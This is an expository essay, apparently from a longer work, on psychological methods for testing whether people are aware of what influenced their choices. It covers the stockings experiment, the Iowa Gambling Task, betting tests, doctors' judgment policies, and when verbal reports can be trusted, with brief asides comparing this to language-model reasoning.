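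After studying letter strings, people do slightly better than chance at judging sequences of musical tones that follow the same grammar, which knowledge of letter pairs cannot explain. Shanks and St. John suppose that participants have learned a few simple patterns, such as that the first two symbols are never the same, and could report them if asked. This is plausible, but Shanks and St. John do not describe anyone testing whether participants can report these patterns.

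Sometimes even the experimenter has trouble spotting the by-product. In a 1990 study, people did arithmetic with four-digit numbers that, unknown to them, all contained a single 3. They were later shown pairs of new numbers and asked which one in each pair they had seen before. They tended to pick the number containing a 3, but could not report anything about 3s. However, if the other digits are random, about 31% of numbers with a single 3 have a repeated digit, compared with 54% of numbers without a 3. As Perruchet recounts, later researchers found that people succeeded at least partly by rejecting numbers with repeated digits, which a question about 3s would not reveal.

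### The stockings experiment

Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect of position by accident. Posing as consumer researchers in shops, they had tried unsuccessfully to manipulate the smell of the clothes on display. In one study, 378 passers-by compared four different nightgowns, and in the other, 52 compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The interviewer asked each person which item was the best quality and then why they had chosen it.

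In both studies people favoured items on the right. The right-most pair of stockings was almost four times as popular as the left-most. Shoppers explained their choice by features such as the stockings' quality, never by position, and when asked, virtually all denied that position had an effect. In a fuller report of these experiments in 1978, Wilson and Nisbett concluded that people's introspective reports may be a poor guide to what influenced them.

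The same year, the psychologists Smith and Miller objected that the shoppers were probably not responding to position at all. Newell and Shanks, who endorse the objection, describe a decision rule that would produce the same result:

1. The shopper examines the stockings one pair at a time, from left to right. (Wilson and Nisbett confirmed that shoppers did this.)
2. The shopper compares the quality of each pair with that of the pair before.
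3. If the new pair is no worse, the shopper now prefers it.
4. Since the pairs are identical, none is ever worse, and the preference moves along the row to the last pair.

Position matters here only because it determines the order in which the shopper looks at the stockings. The rule is about quality. On this account, the shoppers were right to give quality as their reason and to deny that position had influenced them, so the question about position fails the information criterion. Newell and Shanks compare the shopper to someone who views one apartment a day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be strange to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

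### Testing the objection

If shoppers followed the rule strictly, they would all choose the right-most pair, but some chose the left-most. A looser version, in which each new pair has an even chance of replacing the current favourite, fits better. Shoppers would then choose the first and second pairs one time in eight each, the third one time in four and the last half the time. That would make the right-most pair four times as popular as the left-most, which is close to what Nisbett and Wilson found. Comparing the stockings in sequence could therefore produce an effect of the right size, but this doesn't show that shoppers compared them this way.

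An experiment in which some shoppers had to start from the right could help to decide. The rule predicts that they would favour the left-most pair. If they still favoured the right-most, position itself would matter after all. Newell and Shanks argue that anyone claiming an unconscious influence must show that shoppers deny comparing the stockings in sequence. This is fair, but their own account also needs evidence that shoppers made this comparison.

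The philosopher Louise Antony, in a commentary published with Newell and Shanks's review, asks why no shopper reported the rule. They reply that part of the rule comes from the situation, which encourages people to work from left to right, and that shoppers did report its crucial component, the comparison of quality. This reply is weak because the stockings did not differ in quality, so comparing their quality cannot explain why a shopper chose one pair over another. The order decided the choice, together with a tendency to prefer the pair they had examined more recently when two pairs were equally good. If that information was responsible for the choice, the awareness test should have asked about it, and no shopper seems to have volunteered it.

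The apartment comparison has the same weakness. The day of the week is the wrong thing to ask about, but if the apartment hunter would have taken whichever apartment came last, the order made the difference, and they may well not know this. Smith and Miller's objection shows that "Did position affect you?" was a poor question. A better one would have been "Would you have chosen this pair if you had looked at it first?" Shoppers who confidently said yes would often have been wrong, which would be evidence that they did not know how the order had affected them.

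Antony also doubts that we can learn much about ordinary decisions from the result. When stockings are identical, people have no reason to prefer one pair, so they can't find one by introspection and may have to guess. Judging introspection by such cases is like judging colour vision in the dark. Newell and Shanks agree that people may solve problems differently in such conditions, though they doubt that the shoppers were making up their reasons. Antony's point limits how far the result generalises, but the shoppers could still have been unaware of what decided their choice.

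### Does knowing the proximal cause amount to knowing the influence?

The *proximal cause* of a decision is the consideration acting at the moment of choice, and a *distal cause* is an earlier factor that produced it. In an example from Newell and Shanks, a mother tells her child that spinach is a good source of iron. Years later, the grown child believes spinach is healthy and orders it from a menu. The diner may have forgotten the mother's advice but can still explain the order perfectly well. Newell and Shanks conclude that it would be wrong to say an unconscious factor influenced the decision.

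The diner chose consciously, for a reason the diner knows. But if the diner would have ordered something else without the mother's advice, the advice influenced the choice, and the diner does not know that it did. Similarly, a language model may write out the considerations behind an answer without mentioning the hint that led to them.

In another commentary on the review, the psychologists Helzer and Dunning argue that people often know which considerations they used but not how the context made them use those considerations. Their example is a well-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. One drug will save 200 of them for certain, while the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. Most people choose the first drug. But when the problem describes the same outcomes as deaths, so that the first drug means 400 people will die, most people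 choose the second. People in the first group can explain that they valued the certainty of saving 200 people, and people in the second that they would rather take a chance than let 400 die, but neither explanation mentions the wording that caused the difference between the groups.

Helzer and Dunning also tested directly whether people know how context affects their choices. They told participants which of two options most of their peers preferred and had them choose one. Then they asked what the participants would have chosen if their peers had preferred the other option. Participants consistently underestimated how much this would have changed their decision. They knew what their peers preferred, because the experimenters had told them, but not how much it influenced them.

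In reply to similar findings, Newell and Shanks argue that imagined circumstances often affect people less than real ones. Someone who agrees to dance in front of an audience for a little money, and then backs out, may have failed to imagine the embarrassment. That may well explain the error, but it doesn't show that people knew how the circumstances would affect them, and it doesn't explain the disease problem. For that problem, Newell and Shanks argue that the choice of wording conveys information and that people are sensitive to what it implies. But people could respond to that information consciously and still not realise that the other wording would have changed their choice.

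An account that leaves out a distal cause can still be true. "Because it's healthy" gives a belief that led the diner to order spinach. The shopper's explanation, "This pair is better quality," is harder to assess. It is false as a description of the stockings, but as an explanation of the choice it is true if the shopper chose the last pair because it seemed better, and false if the shopper settled on that pair first and only then came to see it as better. The shopper would say the same thing in either case. Having shoppers rate each pair before choosing could help tell the two cases apart, although it might also change how they compared the stockings.

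This difference matters even for those who think sceptics have asked too much of introspection. *Telling Just What We Know* argues that the proper target of introspection is the decision process, not its causes. If that is right, failing to mention position is not a failure of introspection, but giving a reason that played no part in the choice still is.

Even a true account can leave out something that would make the person disown the decision. In 2004 Blair and colleagues reported that among both Black and white prison inmates, those with more Afrocentric facial features, such as darker skin and fuller lips, had received harsher sentences. They suggested that this stereotyping happens outside people's awareness. Newell and Shanks respond that the features may not have been the immediate cause. Judges may associate them with some other attribute, such as hostility, and may have consciously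 based their sentences on it. Newell and Shanks give no evidence that judges did so.

Suppose it is right, and a judge gives a defendant a longer sentence because he seemed hostile. The judge's explanation names the proximal cause correctly, but if the defendant's features created the impression of hostility, it leaves out the fact that discredits it. A fair-minded judge who learned this would want to reconsider the sentence. The diner, by contrast, has no reason to send the spinach back after remembering the mother's advice, provided that spinach is healthy.

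Newell and Shanks consider forgotten distal causes irrelevant to understanding a decision if they led to a consideration that the person can report. Accepting this loses little in the diner's case, but in the judge's case it would mean ignoring the one thing the judge needed to know to correct the decision. However, disowning a decision does not prove that the person was unaware earlier. A judge who had known all along why the defendant seemed hostile might also disown the sentence to avoid blame.

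## Whether the test could detect the knowledge: the sensitivity criterion

Even a question about the right influence can fail to bring out what a person knows. In 1986 Lewicki, who also led the quadrant experiment described above, showed people photographs of strangers with personality descriptions. For some participants all the "kind" people had long hair and all the "capable" people had short hair, and for others it was the reverse. When the participants later judged new faces, they said "yes" more often to descriptions that fitted the pattern they had seen. But when Lewicki tested what they could report, nobody mentioned hair. Shanks and St. John object that he had no evidence that participants who knew something about hair would have said so. (Other researchers have also had trouble replicating some of his results.)

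Their *sensitivity criterion* requires an awareness test to be "sensitive to all of the relevant conscious knowledge". They assume that a person has a single store of conscious knowledge and uses it both to act and to report. If someone performs above chance but the awareness test detects nothing, the test may have detected less of that store than the performance measure did. To rule this out, researchers need to show either that the test is exhaustive, meaning that it would detect all the relevant conscious knowledge, or that it detects at least as much as the performance measure does.

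### Two ways to meet the criterion

People don't always report everything they know when asked an open question. In 1978 the psychologist Nelson had people learn a list and take either a free recall test or a recognition test, then gave them the other test on only the items they had missed. People recognized items they had failed to recall, but did not recall items they had failed to recognize. People may also hold back on purpose. Shanks and St. John suggest that participants who hear an open question about a task may not mention the fragments they have noticed because they think the experimenter wants complete rules.

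Recognition is better, but it may not be exhaustive. The psychologists Reingold and Merikle objected in 1988 that it is very hard to show that any test is exhaustive. Nelson's method can show that one test is better than another, but an untried test might be better than both.

A more practical approach is to match the two tests by giving people the same cues in both and changing only the instructions. If the awareness test also encourages people to retrieve whatever they consciously know, the performance task is unlikely to draw out more of that knowledge. The tests in Lewicki's quadrant experiment were far from matched, because participants had to recall the sequences without the screen and keyboard they had used during the task.

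Reingold and Merikle proposed a comparison that avoids the need for an exhaustive test. In a *direct test*, the instructions tell people to use the information in question. An *indirect test* is identical except that its instructions do not mention that information. Conscious knowledge should help people at least as much on the direct test, where they are trying to use it, as on the indirect test. If the information has a larger effect on the indirect test, something other than conscious knowledge must be contributing.

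In a 1990 experiment of nearly this form, Kihlstrom and colleagues played word pairs to patients under general anaesthetic, about 67 times each. When later given the first word of each pair, the patients could not recall the second. But when asked to say whatever word came to mind first, they gave the second word more often than they did for pairs they had not heard. Another team repeated the procedure with a different anaesthetic and found no effect, so the result is not secure. The comparison also has a weakness, since patients trying to recall a word may think of the right one but not say it because it doesn't feel like a memory, whereas patients who are free-associating have no reason to hold it back.

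### How one store of knowledge can give two answers

A simple model shows how much difference this reluctance can make. Suppose that when a person considers whether some feature mattered in a task, memory returns evidence whose strength is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 1 if the person has learned about the feature and 0 if not.

In free report, the person mentions a feature only if the evidence for it is stronger than 2, perhaps to avoid saying something foolish. This threshold is one standard deviation above the mean for a feature the person has learned about, so the person doesn't mention such a feature 84% of the time.

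Now the experimenter names two features, one that the person has learned about and one that had nothing to do with the task, and asks which one mattered. The person picks the one with stronger evidence. The difference in strength has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √2, so the person is right with probability Φ(1/√2), or about 76%, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. With 20 learned features, the person would mention about 3 in free report but get about 15 right in the forced choice, where guessing would give 10.

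Both answers come from the same evidence. The person's silence reflects a *reporting threshold*, the strength that evidence must reach before the person will mention it. The threshold also determines how much an omission should count as evidence of unawareness, using the ratio from Bayes' rule introduced at the start:

| Speaks up when evidence exceeds | Silent with the knowledge | Silent without it | Ratio |
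|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 98% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 84% | 1.7 |
| 0 | 16% | 50% | 3.2 |

For the cautious person in the top row, silence is almost no evidence of being unaware. Experimenters can lower the threshold by inviting guesses, but then people who know nothing will also name the feature more often, so a mention becomes weaker evidence of awareness. A second attempt also helps if the strength of the evidence varies from one occasion to the next, which is one reason to sample a language model's reasoning more than once.

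The model shows that someone can perform well without reporting the knowledge, even if they have no second, unconscious store of it. It does not show that the weak evidence was conscious, and people who believe in unconscious knowledge could accept all of its numbers.

### What players know in the Iowa Gambling Task

The best-studied dispute about sensitivity concerns a card game that neurologists at the University of Iowa devised in the 1990s. Players draw 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. They win play money on every card, and on some cards they also lose some.

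| Deck | Win per card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Nobody tells the players any of this, or how long the game will last. The bad decks are tempting at first. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* sets out a card order in which deck B pays $100 eight times in a row before its first loss.

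In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) stopped the game after 20 cards and then after every ten. Each time they asked two open questions: "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game", and how the player felt about it. They used the answers to divide the game into periods. In the "prehunch" period, players said they had no idea what was happening. In the "hunch" period, which began around card 50 on average, they liked or distrusted certain decks but were unsure. In the "conceptual" period, from around card 80, they could say which decks were good and why.

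Bechara's team reported that healthy players began to favour the good decks in the prehunch period. The players' skin also began to conduct electricity slightly better, a sign of arousal, just before they drew from a bad deck. The researchers concluded that nonconscious biases had guided the players before conscious knowledge did. They took this to support the *somatic marker hypothesis*, which holds that bodily signals of emotion, learned from earlier outcomes, steer people towards good options and away from bad ones.

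Whatever the test's sensitivity, players may have had no unreported knowledge in the prehunch period because they weren't yet choosing well. Newell and Shanks point out that the preference for good decks in that period was not statistically significant, and two later teams that asked the same questions found no such preference at all.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, tested the open questions themselves. They assigned 40 students at random to two groups. One group answered the original questions, and the other answered a detailed questionnaire at the same points in the game. It asked players to:

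- rate each deck and explain the rating;
- estimate the average net result of drawing from each deck;
- estimate each deck's usual win, how many cards in ten would carry a loss, and the average size of the loss;
- name the deck they would choose if they had to draw from it for the rest of the game.

The researchers used the third set of answers to calculate what a player ought to expect from each deck:

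expected result per card = win − (losses in ten cards ÷ 10) × average loss.

If a player reported deck D's wins and losses exactly right, the average gain per card would come to $50 − (1/10) × $250, or $25. This calculation could reveal knowledge in a player who remembered the wins and losses but had never combined them.

When first questioned, after 20 cards, 80% of the players gave their highest rating to a good deck, and 85% named a good deck as the one they would keep. Two of the four decks counted as good, so guessing would have given 50%. If all 20 players had been guessing, the chance of a result of 80% or higher would have been below 1%. If only the players who did not know were guessing, the figures suggest that 60% to 70% did know. Players in the other group, who were asked the original questions, reached the hunch period at about card 50, much as Bechara's players had.

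Newell and Shanks contrast these figures with the 1997 study, in which nobody reached the hunch period before card 30. The contrast is a little misleading because the two teams defined a good deck differently. Maia and McClelland counted as good the two decks that had paid the player best so far, which early in the game are often the $100 decks. This is a fair standard for judging a player's choices, but some players who counted as knowledgeable on the questionnaire at card 20 may have been praising decks that Bechara's team considered bad.

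In a later exchange, Maia and McClelland (2005) reported that by card 50, at least 80% of their players knew on every measure that the $50 decks were the good ones. Those measures included estimates of the decks' results, so most players could give a numerical basis for their preference when answers to the open questions typically showed only a hunch. The questionnaire was clearly more sensitive than the open questions, but probably by less than comparing card 20 with card 50 suggests.

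Maia and McClelland also checked whether players who chose well could say which decks were good. Nearly all of them could, and nearly all gave estimates that would have justified their choices. One of the few exceptions played almost at random for most of the game, so his or her good choices were probably luck. Another gave numbers that did not favour the deck she was choosing, but she gave an adequate reason for choosing it when she explained herself in her own words. The numerical questions had missed knowledge that she could report freely, which illustrates how hard it is to show that any one test is exhaustive.

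Overall, players' answers identified a good deck more reliably than their choices did, perhaps because they were still exploring the other decks. If anything, their behaviour was the less sensitive measure of what they knew. This undermines the 1997 argument but doesn't show that conscious knowledge controlled the choices. Maia and McClelland acknowledge that the same knowledge could inform players' answers and also guide their choices without a conscious step.

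### The reply from Iowa

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, conceded that the new results undermine the traditional method of "simply asking individuals to declare what they know". But they defended the hypothesis, arguing that its central claim is that emotional signals help people decide, whether or not those people also have conscious knowledge of the situation. This defence is reasonable, but it gives up the part of the 1997 conclusion that bears on unawareness.

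Their main evidence for the hypothesis comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. Some of these patients could say which decks were bad but still drew from them, and their skin conductance did not rise beforehand. Maia and McClelland suggest that the patients had trouble abandoning decks that had started well. When other researchers reordered the cards so that the $100 decks no longer had an early advantage, such patients played about as well as healthy people. On either explanation, people can correctly report what they know and still not act on it.

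The skin responses may not precede awareness either. In several studies that Newell and Shanks review, players knew about the decks by around card 20 and chose well by around card 40. In one of those studies, skin conductance did not distinguish good decks from bad until around card 80. Another team found a difference at around card 30, before players' choices improved, but those players already showed awareness. The responses may also reflect uncertainty more than danger, since they were stronger before draws from the good decks when researchers changed the payoffs to give those decks the larger wins and losses.

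Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, asked players every ten cards what they knew about the game and recorded their skin conductance. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* reports that they found no difference between the decks in players' anticipatory skin responses at any stage. Most players had partial knowledge from around card 20, although few understood the game well. Partial knowledge was enough to play well, as it may have been in Lewicki's quadrant experiment.

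### Betting as a test of awareness

Detailed questions might create the knowledge they are supposed to measure. Persaud (2009) argues in *Post-decision wagering* that this is why the two teams disagreed. A player who has to rate four decks may compare them for the first time in order to answer. At least in the first round of questions, at card 20, players could not have learned what to look for from an earlier round. The two groups in Maia and McClelland's experiment also did not differ significantly in how often they chose the $50 decks, though with 20 players in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The next section covers further problems with the timing of questions.

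Persaud and two colleagues proposed a test that uses bets instead of questions. After each decision, the person bets a small or a large amount on it. Someone who knows that the decision is good should bet high to earn more, which gives them a reason not to hide what they know. Researchers also don't have to ask about "awareness" or "confidence", words that people interpret differently.

In their version of the gambling task, players bet £10 or £20 on each card. They began to favour the good decks at around card 40 but did not bet more on them until around card 70. The researchers concluded that for about 30 cards the players had used unconscious information to choose well.

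Newell and Shanks find this hard to believe, since other studies found that most players could rate the decks sensibly by card 20. The bets may have been a less sensitive test than the questions. One likely reason is *loss aversion*, the tendency to mind losing a sum more than one enjoys winning it. Suppose a person minds losses twice as much, and wins the stake when right but loses it when wrong. That person will prefer the larger bet only if the chance of being right is above two in three. Someone who is 60% sure will therefore bet low every time, despite having some knowledge and being aware of it.

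Two experiments provide evidence of this. In a grammar-learning experiment by the psychologists Dienes and Seth, more risk-averse people placed lower bets, but their stated confidence was unrelated to their risk aversion. When Konstantinidis and Shanks changed the gambling task in 2013 so that loss aversion no longer affected the bets, players' bets closely matched their choices of deck. The 30-card gap therefore probably reflects caution about money.

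As with free report, a person can also have a separate threshold for betting high. Persaud's team had used bets to test a man with blindsight, who could accurately judge objects in a part of his visual field where he reported seeing nothing. He often bet low when he was right. Clifford and colleagues showed that a model could produce the same pattern while using a single source of visual evidence for both the judgement and the bet. Persaud replies that the man must still have used the evidence differently for the judgement and the bet, which is hard to explain unless he lacked awareness. But a person can require stronger evidence before risking money than before giving an answer, so a low bet does not settle whether he was aware of anything.

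### Doctors who recognise their own judgements

The gambling task tests whether people know which option is better. Another line of research tests whether people know how they weigh information, which is closer to awareness of the effect. In a typical study, an expert judges many cases that differ in several ways. The researchers use regression to estimate how much weight the expert gave each piece of information, and they call this set of weights the expert's *judgment policy*. They then ask the expert how much each piece mattered.

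Experts' reports of how they weigh information have often matched their judgements poorly. In a 1972 study of 13 stockbrokers choosing stocks, the weights the brokers reported correlated only 0.34 with the weights researchers inferred from their choices by regression. But people may know how they make their judgements and still find it difficult to describe them as a list of numbers. Experts in these studies also report their weights just once, after as many as several hundred judgements, whereas the regression uses every judgement, so its estimates are much less noisy.

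Newell and Shanks describe a recognition test that Harries and colleagues ran in 2000. General practitioners had decided whether to prescribe treatments such as cholesterol-lowering drugs to 130 imaginary patients, each described by 13 details such as age and blood pressure, and had rated the importance of each detail. Ten months later, the researchers showed each doctor 12 bar charts, one of their own and 11 from other doctors in the study. Each chart showed the weight of each detail, inferred from one doctor's decisions. The doctor picked the three charts that seemed closest to their own way of deciding. A second set of 12 charts showed the importance ratings instead.

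Doctors included their own chart among the three 48% of the time for the inferred weights and 50% of the time for the ratings, compared with 25% expected by chance. If each doctor either recognised their chart or guessed, about a third recognised it.

Nisbett and Wilson's explanation that people report correctly by applying a shared theory does not fit this result well. A shared theory about how doctors prescribe would lead every doctor towards the same typical-looking charts and would give them no advantage in finding their own. The doctors must have known something about how they differed from their colleagues, though they could have learned it by noticing their own past prescriptions, without observing the process itself.

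The recognition test accounts for only part of the gap between reported and inferred weights. In the earlier studies by Reilly and Doherty that introduced the method, the inferred weights almost always predicted people's further judgements better than the reported weights did. Some of that advantage may come from noise in a single set of ratings, and some from habits that people cannot report. A better interview might narrow the gap further. Ikomi and Guion used structured interviews with 19 flight instructors, and for 12 of them, the policies they described predicted their judgements better than the regression weights did.

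### Can a test be too sensitive?

All these results suggest that a better test detects more knowledge. But a recognition or forced-choice test may also detect knowledge that is not conscious. A player could give deck C the highest rating without knowing why it seems attractive, and a doctor could pick out a chart because it felt vaguely familiar. If so, a test can count unconscious knowledge as awareness, which is the opposite error from missing conscious knowledge.

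*Implicit learning: Below the subjective threshold* (Dienes and Berry, 1997) answers Shanks and St. John by distinguishing two standards. Knowledge is below the *objective threshold* if people perform at chance on a test that asks for it directly. It is below the *subjective threshold* if they perform above chance but do not know that they know. The terms come from research on subliminal perception. Cheesman and Merikle (1984) found that very faint stimuli could affect people who said they were only guessing, but not people who really were at chance when asked whether a stimulus had appeared.

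The artificial grammar experiments show why the choice of standard matters. In one study, people who had spent ten minutes with the letter strings then classified 63% of new strings correctly. When the researchers applied the rules these people had written down, they got only 53% right, barely better than chance, so the free reports left out most of the knowledge. In another study, Dulany and colleagues asked people to mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong, and the marks accounted for their performance almost exactly. This knowledge was above the objective threshold, but that doesn't show that people knew they were doing better than guessing.

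Dienes and Berry describe two criteria for unconscious knowledge. Under the *guessing criterion*, knowledge is unconscious if people are right more often than chance when they say they are guessing. Under the *zero-correlation criterion*, it is unconscious if their confidence is unrelated to whether they are right.

A high reporting threshold can produce the first pattern but not the second. If the person in the forced choice described earlier says "I'm guessing" whenever the two strengths differ by less than 1, they will be right on about 62% of those trials, which meets the guessing criterion. Yet they may have had some sense of the answer and used "guessing" to mean "not very sure". They will be right on about 86% of the remaining trials, so confidence is related to accuracy, which the zero-correlation criterion correctly detects. The zero-correlation criterion is therefore better, provided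 the confidence ratings are precise enough to reveal any relation.

Better incentives can also make the guessing criterion more convincing. Persaud describes a form of betting in which people cannot lose money and choose whether to bet on their own answer or on a random process. Dienes and Seth found that risk aversion did not affect this choice. People who bet on the random process still classified strings better than chance, so they apparently had no confidence in knowledge they were using.

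Dienes and Berry prefer the subjective threshold because it is closer to what people ordinarily mean by "unconscious". They also think it may mark a real difference between kinds of knowledge. For example, knowledge below the threshold might transfer less easily to new tasks or hold up better when people are distracted. They say that convincing evidence for this was not yet available.

Someone who is certain of an answer may not know where it came from. Native speakers, for example, can be sure that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say which rule it breaks. High confidence in an answer therefore does not show awareness of what influenced it. A test of that awareness would have to ask for confidence in a statement about the influence, such as "I chose this pair because I looked at it last."

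Omitting an influence from a free report does not show that knowledge of it was below either threshold. The shoppers who explained their choice of stockings without mentioning position had not taken a forced-choice test, so they could not have scored at chance on one, and they had not said they were guessing about what influenced them.

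## Whether a later answer shows what was known at the time

Researchers usually ask about an influence after it has had its effect, and by then the person's knowledge may have changed. They may have forgotten an influence they knew about, or since worked out one they didn't, so even a sincere denial or admission may not show what they knew at the time. Newell and Shanks's immediacy criterion, introduced earlier, is meant to prevent both problems, but it allows a test during the behaviour only if the test doesn't change it.

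In a 2003 study, Evans and colleagues probably asked participants what had influenced their judgments too late to find out what they knew at the time. Participants learned to predict how suitable fictional candidates were for a job from their scores on several ability tests, some of which were irrelevant. They judged 80 to 100 candidates with feedback and 40 more without it, and only then rated the relevance of each test. They did this for three jobs in one session, and the tests were labelled with the same letters each time. In one experiment, their ratings distinguished relevant from irrelevant tests for only one of the three jobs, and Evans's team concluded that the learning had been largely implicit. Newell and Shanks reply that participants had plenty of opportunity to forget what they had learned, or to confuse test B for one job with test B for another.

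### The tone and the shock

Shanks and St. John use a simple example to show what a later test can reveal. A person hears a tone and then receives an electric shock. Later the experimenter plays the tone again and finds that the person's skin conducts electricity better, so the person has learned something. The experimenter also asks whether the person expects a shock. There are three possibilities:

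- The person remembers the tone and the shock. This includes remembering that the shock followed the tone, so the learning does not count as unconscious.
- The person has forgotten the episode but knows that the tone predicts a shock, as people often know a fact without remembering where they learned it. Shanks and St. John would not call this learning unconscious either, because the person is aware of the link.
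- The person neither remembers the episode nor knows of the link, but their skin reacts anyway. Only this result counts as evidence that they learned the link unconsciously.

A person who has forgotten the episode but knows of the link may have worked it out from their own reaction, by noticing that the tone makes them tense and reasoning that it must signal something unpleasant. They are then aware of the link now but may not have been when they learned it. Shanks and St. John mention this possibility and admit that they do not know how to rule it out.

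Their conclusion about the person who knows nothing is also open to doubt, because that person may have noticed the link at the time and then forgotten it, while the bodily reaction outlasted the memory. Shanks and St. John accept that it is a big step to infer from someone's later ignorance that they were unaware earlier, but argue that researchers will have to take it because awareness is so hard to test at the moment of learning. It is hard to test then, but that is no reason to think that forgetting is rare.

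There is some evidence that people infer links from their own reactions. In *Evaluative conditioning and conscious knowledge of contingencies*, Bar-Anan, De Houwer and Nosek (2010) ran two experiments with a total of 1,161 people. They showed participants cartoon characters next to pleasant or unpleasant pictures and words, then asked how much they liked each character and then what it had appeared with. Other characters appeared with nothing pleasant or unpleasant, to test whether people who liked such a character would wrongly remember pleasant pictures beside it. They concluded that people's memories of the pairings rested partly on the real pairings and partly on attitudes they already had.

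This complicates another of their findings, that the pairings changed how much people liked a character only if they remembered the pairings. If liking a character helps to produce the memory, that could explain some of the correlation, and the finding would be weaker evidence that people must be aware of a pairing for it to affect them.

The same problem may affect the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players could rate the decks sensibly from early in the game. In a commentary on Newell and Shanks's review, the philosophers Ogilvie and Carruthers suggest that a player asked to rate a deck may imagine drawing from it and notice how that feels. The rating would then reflect a feeling that had guided the player's choices all along, and the player might have made no conscious judgement about the deck until asked for one.

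### When verbal reports can be trusted

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed a model of how people report their own thinking. In this model, short-term memory holds the few items a person is attending to, perhaps four at a time, and people can report these directly. New items can displace them within seconds. Some items reach long-term memory, but the person must then retrieve them, and may fail or retrieve something similar instead. When a process runs without attention, such as recognising a face, people can report only its result.

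Under the model, two kinds of report are preferable. In the first, people think aloud, saying whatever passes through their minds as they work. This may slow them down, especially if they have to put images into words, but it should not change how they reach an answer. In the second, people finish a short task and immediately report whatever they remember thinking. Asking people to explain themselves while they work is riskier because they may have to attend to things they would otherwise have ignored.

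Reports are less trustworthy when a question can be answered without consulting memory. Someone who answers yes to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" may be guessing, whereas someone who describes the subgoal unprompted has probably remembered it. People also tend to theorise when asked how they generally solve such problems or why they acted as they did. Ericsson and Simon argue that much of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence came from such questions, often asked after the relevant thoughts had left short-term memory. The poor answers therefore don't show that people were unaware of those thoughts when they had them.

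Participants could not answer some of the questions from memory, because they had never had the information. People cannot remember why they behaved differently from participants in another group, since they never made that comparison. This is a particular problem when testing whether people were aware of a factor's effect. To say whether position affected a choice, a shopper has to compare that choice with one they never made under other conditions. Unless the shopper noticed a preference changing, even an immediate answer will be an inference. Awareness of the factor itself is easier to test, because a person can remember having seen it.

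A person may notice a factor and fail to report it moments later. In 1931 the psychologist Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once, and gave them a hint by setting one of the cords swinging. People who said the solution came to them in a single step did not mention the hint, but everyone who described more than one step did. Ericsson and Simon suggest that information that leads straight to a solution may stay in short-term memory too briefly for people to report it. This would explain the omissions, but a simpler possibility is that some people never noticed the hint.

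People can also give up a correct belief. In a 1977 experiment by Williams, participants had to work out the rule by which the experimenter called certain sentences correct, but the feedback was only partly reliable. They learned to respond correctly, yet afterwards some seemed unaware of the rule. Ericsson and Simon suggest that these participants may have found the rule, or one close to it, and dropped it when the feedback seemed to contradict it. Someone who did this would sincerely deny the rule at the end despite having used it earlier. In a 1965 study by O'Connell, the feedback was also incomplete, but people stated their current theory on every trial, and those theories did account for their behaviour.

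Practice can have a similar effect. Dean and Martin found in 1966 that people often learned new word pairs using associations from earlier lists, and could report doing so. After ten extra rounds of practice they reported fewer such associations, presumably because they no longer needed them. A researcher who waited until people had mastered the list would underestimate how many had consciously used the associations to learn it.

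### How questions during a task can change it

Asking sooner leaves less time to forget an influence or to work it out afterwards, but the question may draw attention to it. Baeyens and colleagues encountered this problem in 1990. Participants saw a picture they felt neutral about, followed by one they liked, disliked or also felt neutral about, and each pair was repeated ten times. They came to like the neutral pictures that preceded liked ones and to dislike those that preceded disliked ones.

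Afterwards the researchers showed each of the first pictures again and asked which picture had followed it. If a participant got this wrong, the researchers asked whether the second picture had been liked, disliked or neutral. A participant who failed both questions counted as unaware of that pair. By this test, people were aware of only 18% of the pairs, and their liking changed just as much for the pairs they were unaware of.

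A second group also had to say, in the four seconds before the second picture of each pair appeared, whether they expected a liked, disliked or neutral one. On the later test, this group appeared to be aware of 77% of the pairs. Their liking did not change significantly for the few pairs they could not predict. Shanks and St. John conclude that the questions had directed attention to the pairs and so created some of the awareness they were supposed to measure.

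That is the most natural explanation, but the questions may also have prevented forgetting. Someone who notices a pair and says so on each repetition gets practice at remembering it. If the questions mainly prevented forgetting, the first group may have been aware of many more than 18% of the pairs at the time. A rise from 18% to 77% on a later test is consistent with either explanation, and both effects probably contributed.

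Some measures draw less attention to the link. In Lovibond's experiment with slides and shocks, described earlier, people used a pointer to show how strongly they expected a shock from moment to moment, and were asked directly what they had noticed only in an interview at the end. In a 1989 experiment, Marinkovic and colleagues disguised a link between an odour and a shock as part of a memory test for odours, and had people rate their expectation of a shock during each odour. Only people who learned to expect the shock after the right odour showed a stronger skin response to that odour. There was some evidence that this response began after the expectation did, an order that a questionnaire at the end could not have shown.

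In *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning*, Lagnado and colleagues (2006) had people learn to predict an outcome from four cues that were only partly reliable. After each prediction, participants rated how much they had relied on each cue. The researchers compared these ratings with the weights that best explained each person's predictions. They calculated the weights by regression over a moving window of consecutive trials to follow changes as people learned.

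From fairly early in the task, both the ratings and the weights differed between strong and weak cues, and each person's ratings correlated strongly with their weights. In another experiment, having to give ratings did not affect overall accuracy. Speekenbrink and Shanks later extended the method to a task in which the cues' usefulness changed partway through, and people's ratings changed with their use of the cues. These results make it more likely that Evans's participants had known which tests they were using but had forgotten by the time they gave their ratings.

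Lagnado's questions may have had less effect than Baeyens's because Lagnado's participants already had to use the cues to make predictions, so they had reason to pay attention to them. Baeyens's participants did not have to predict the second picture until the researchers asked them to.

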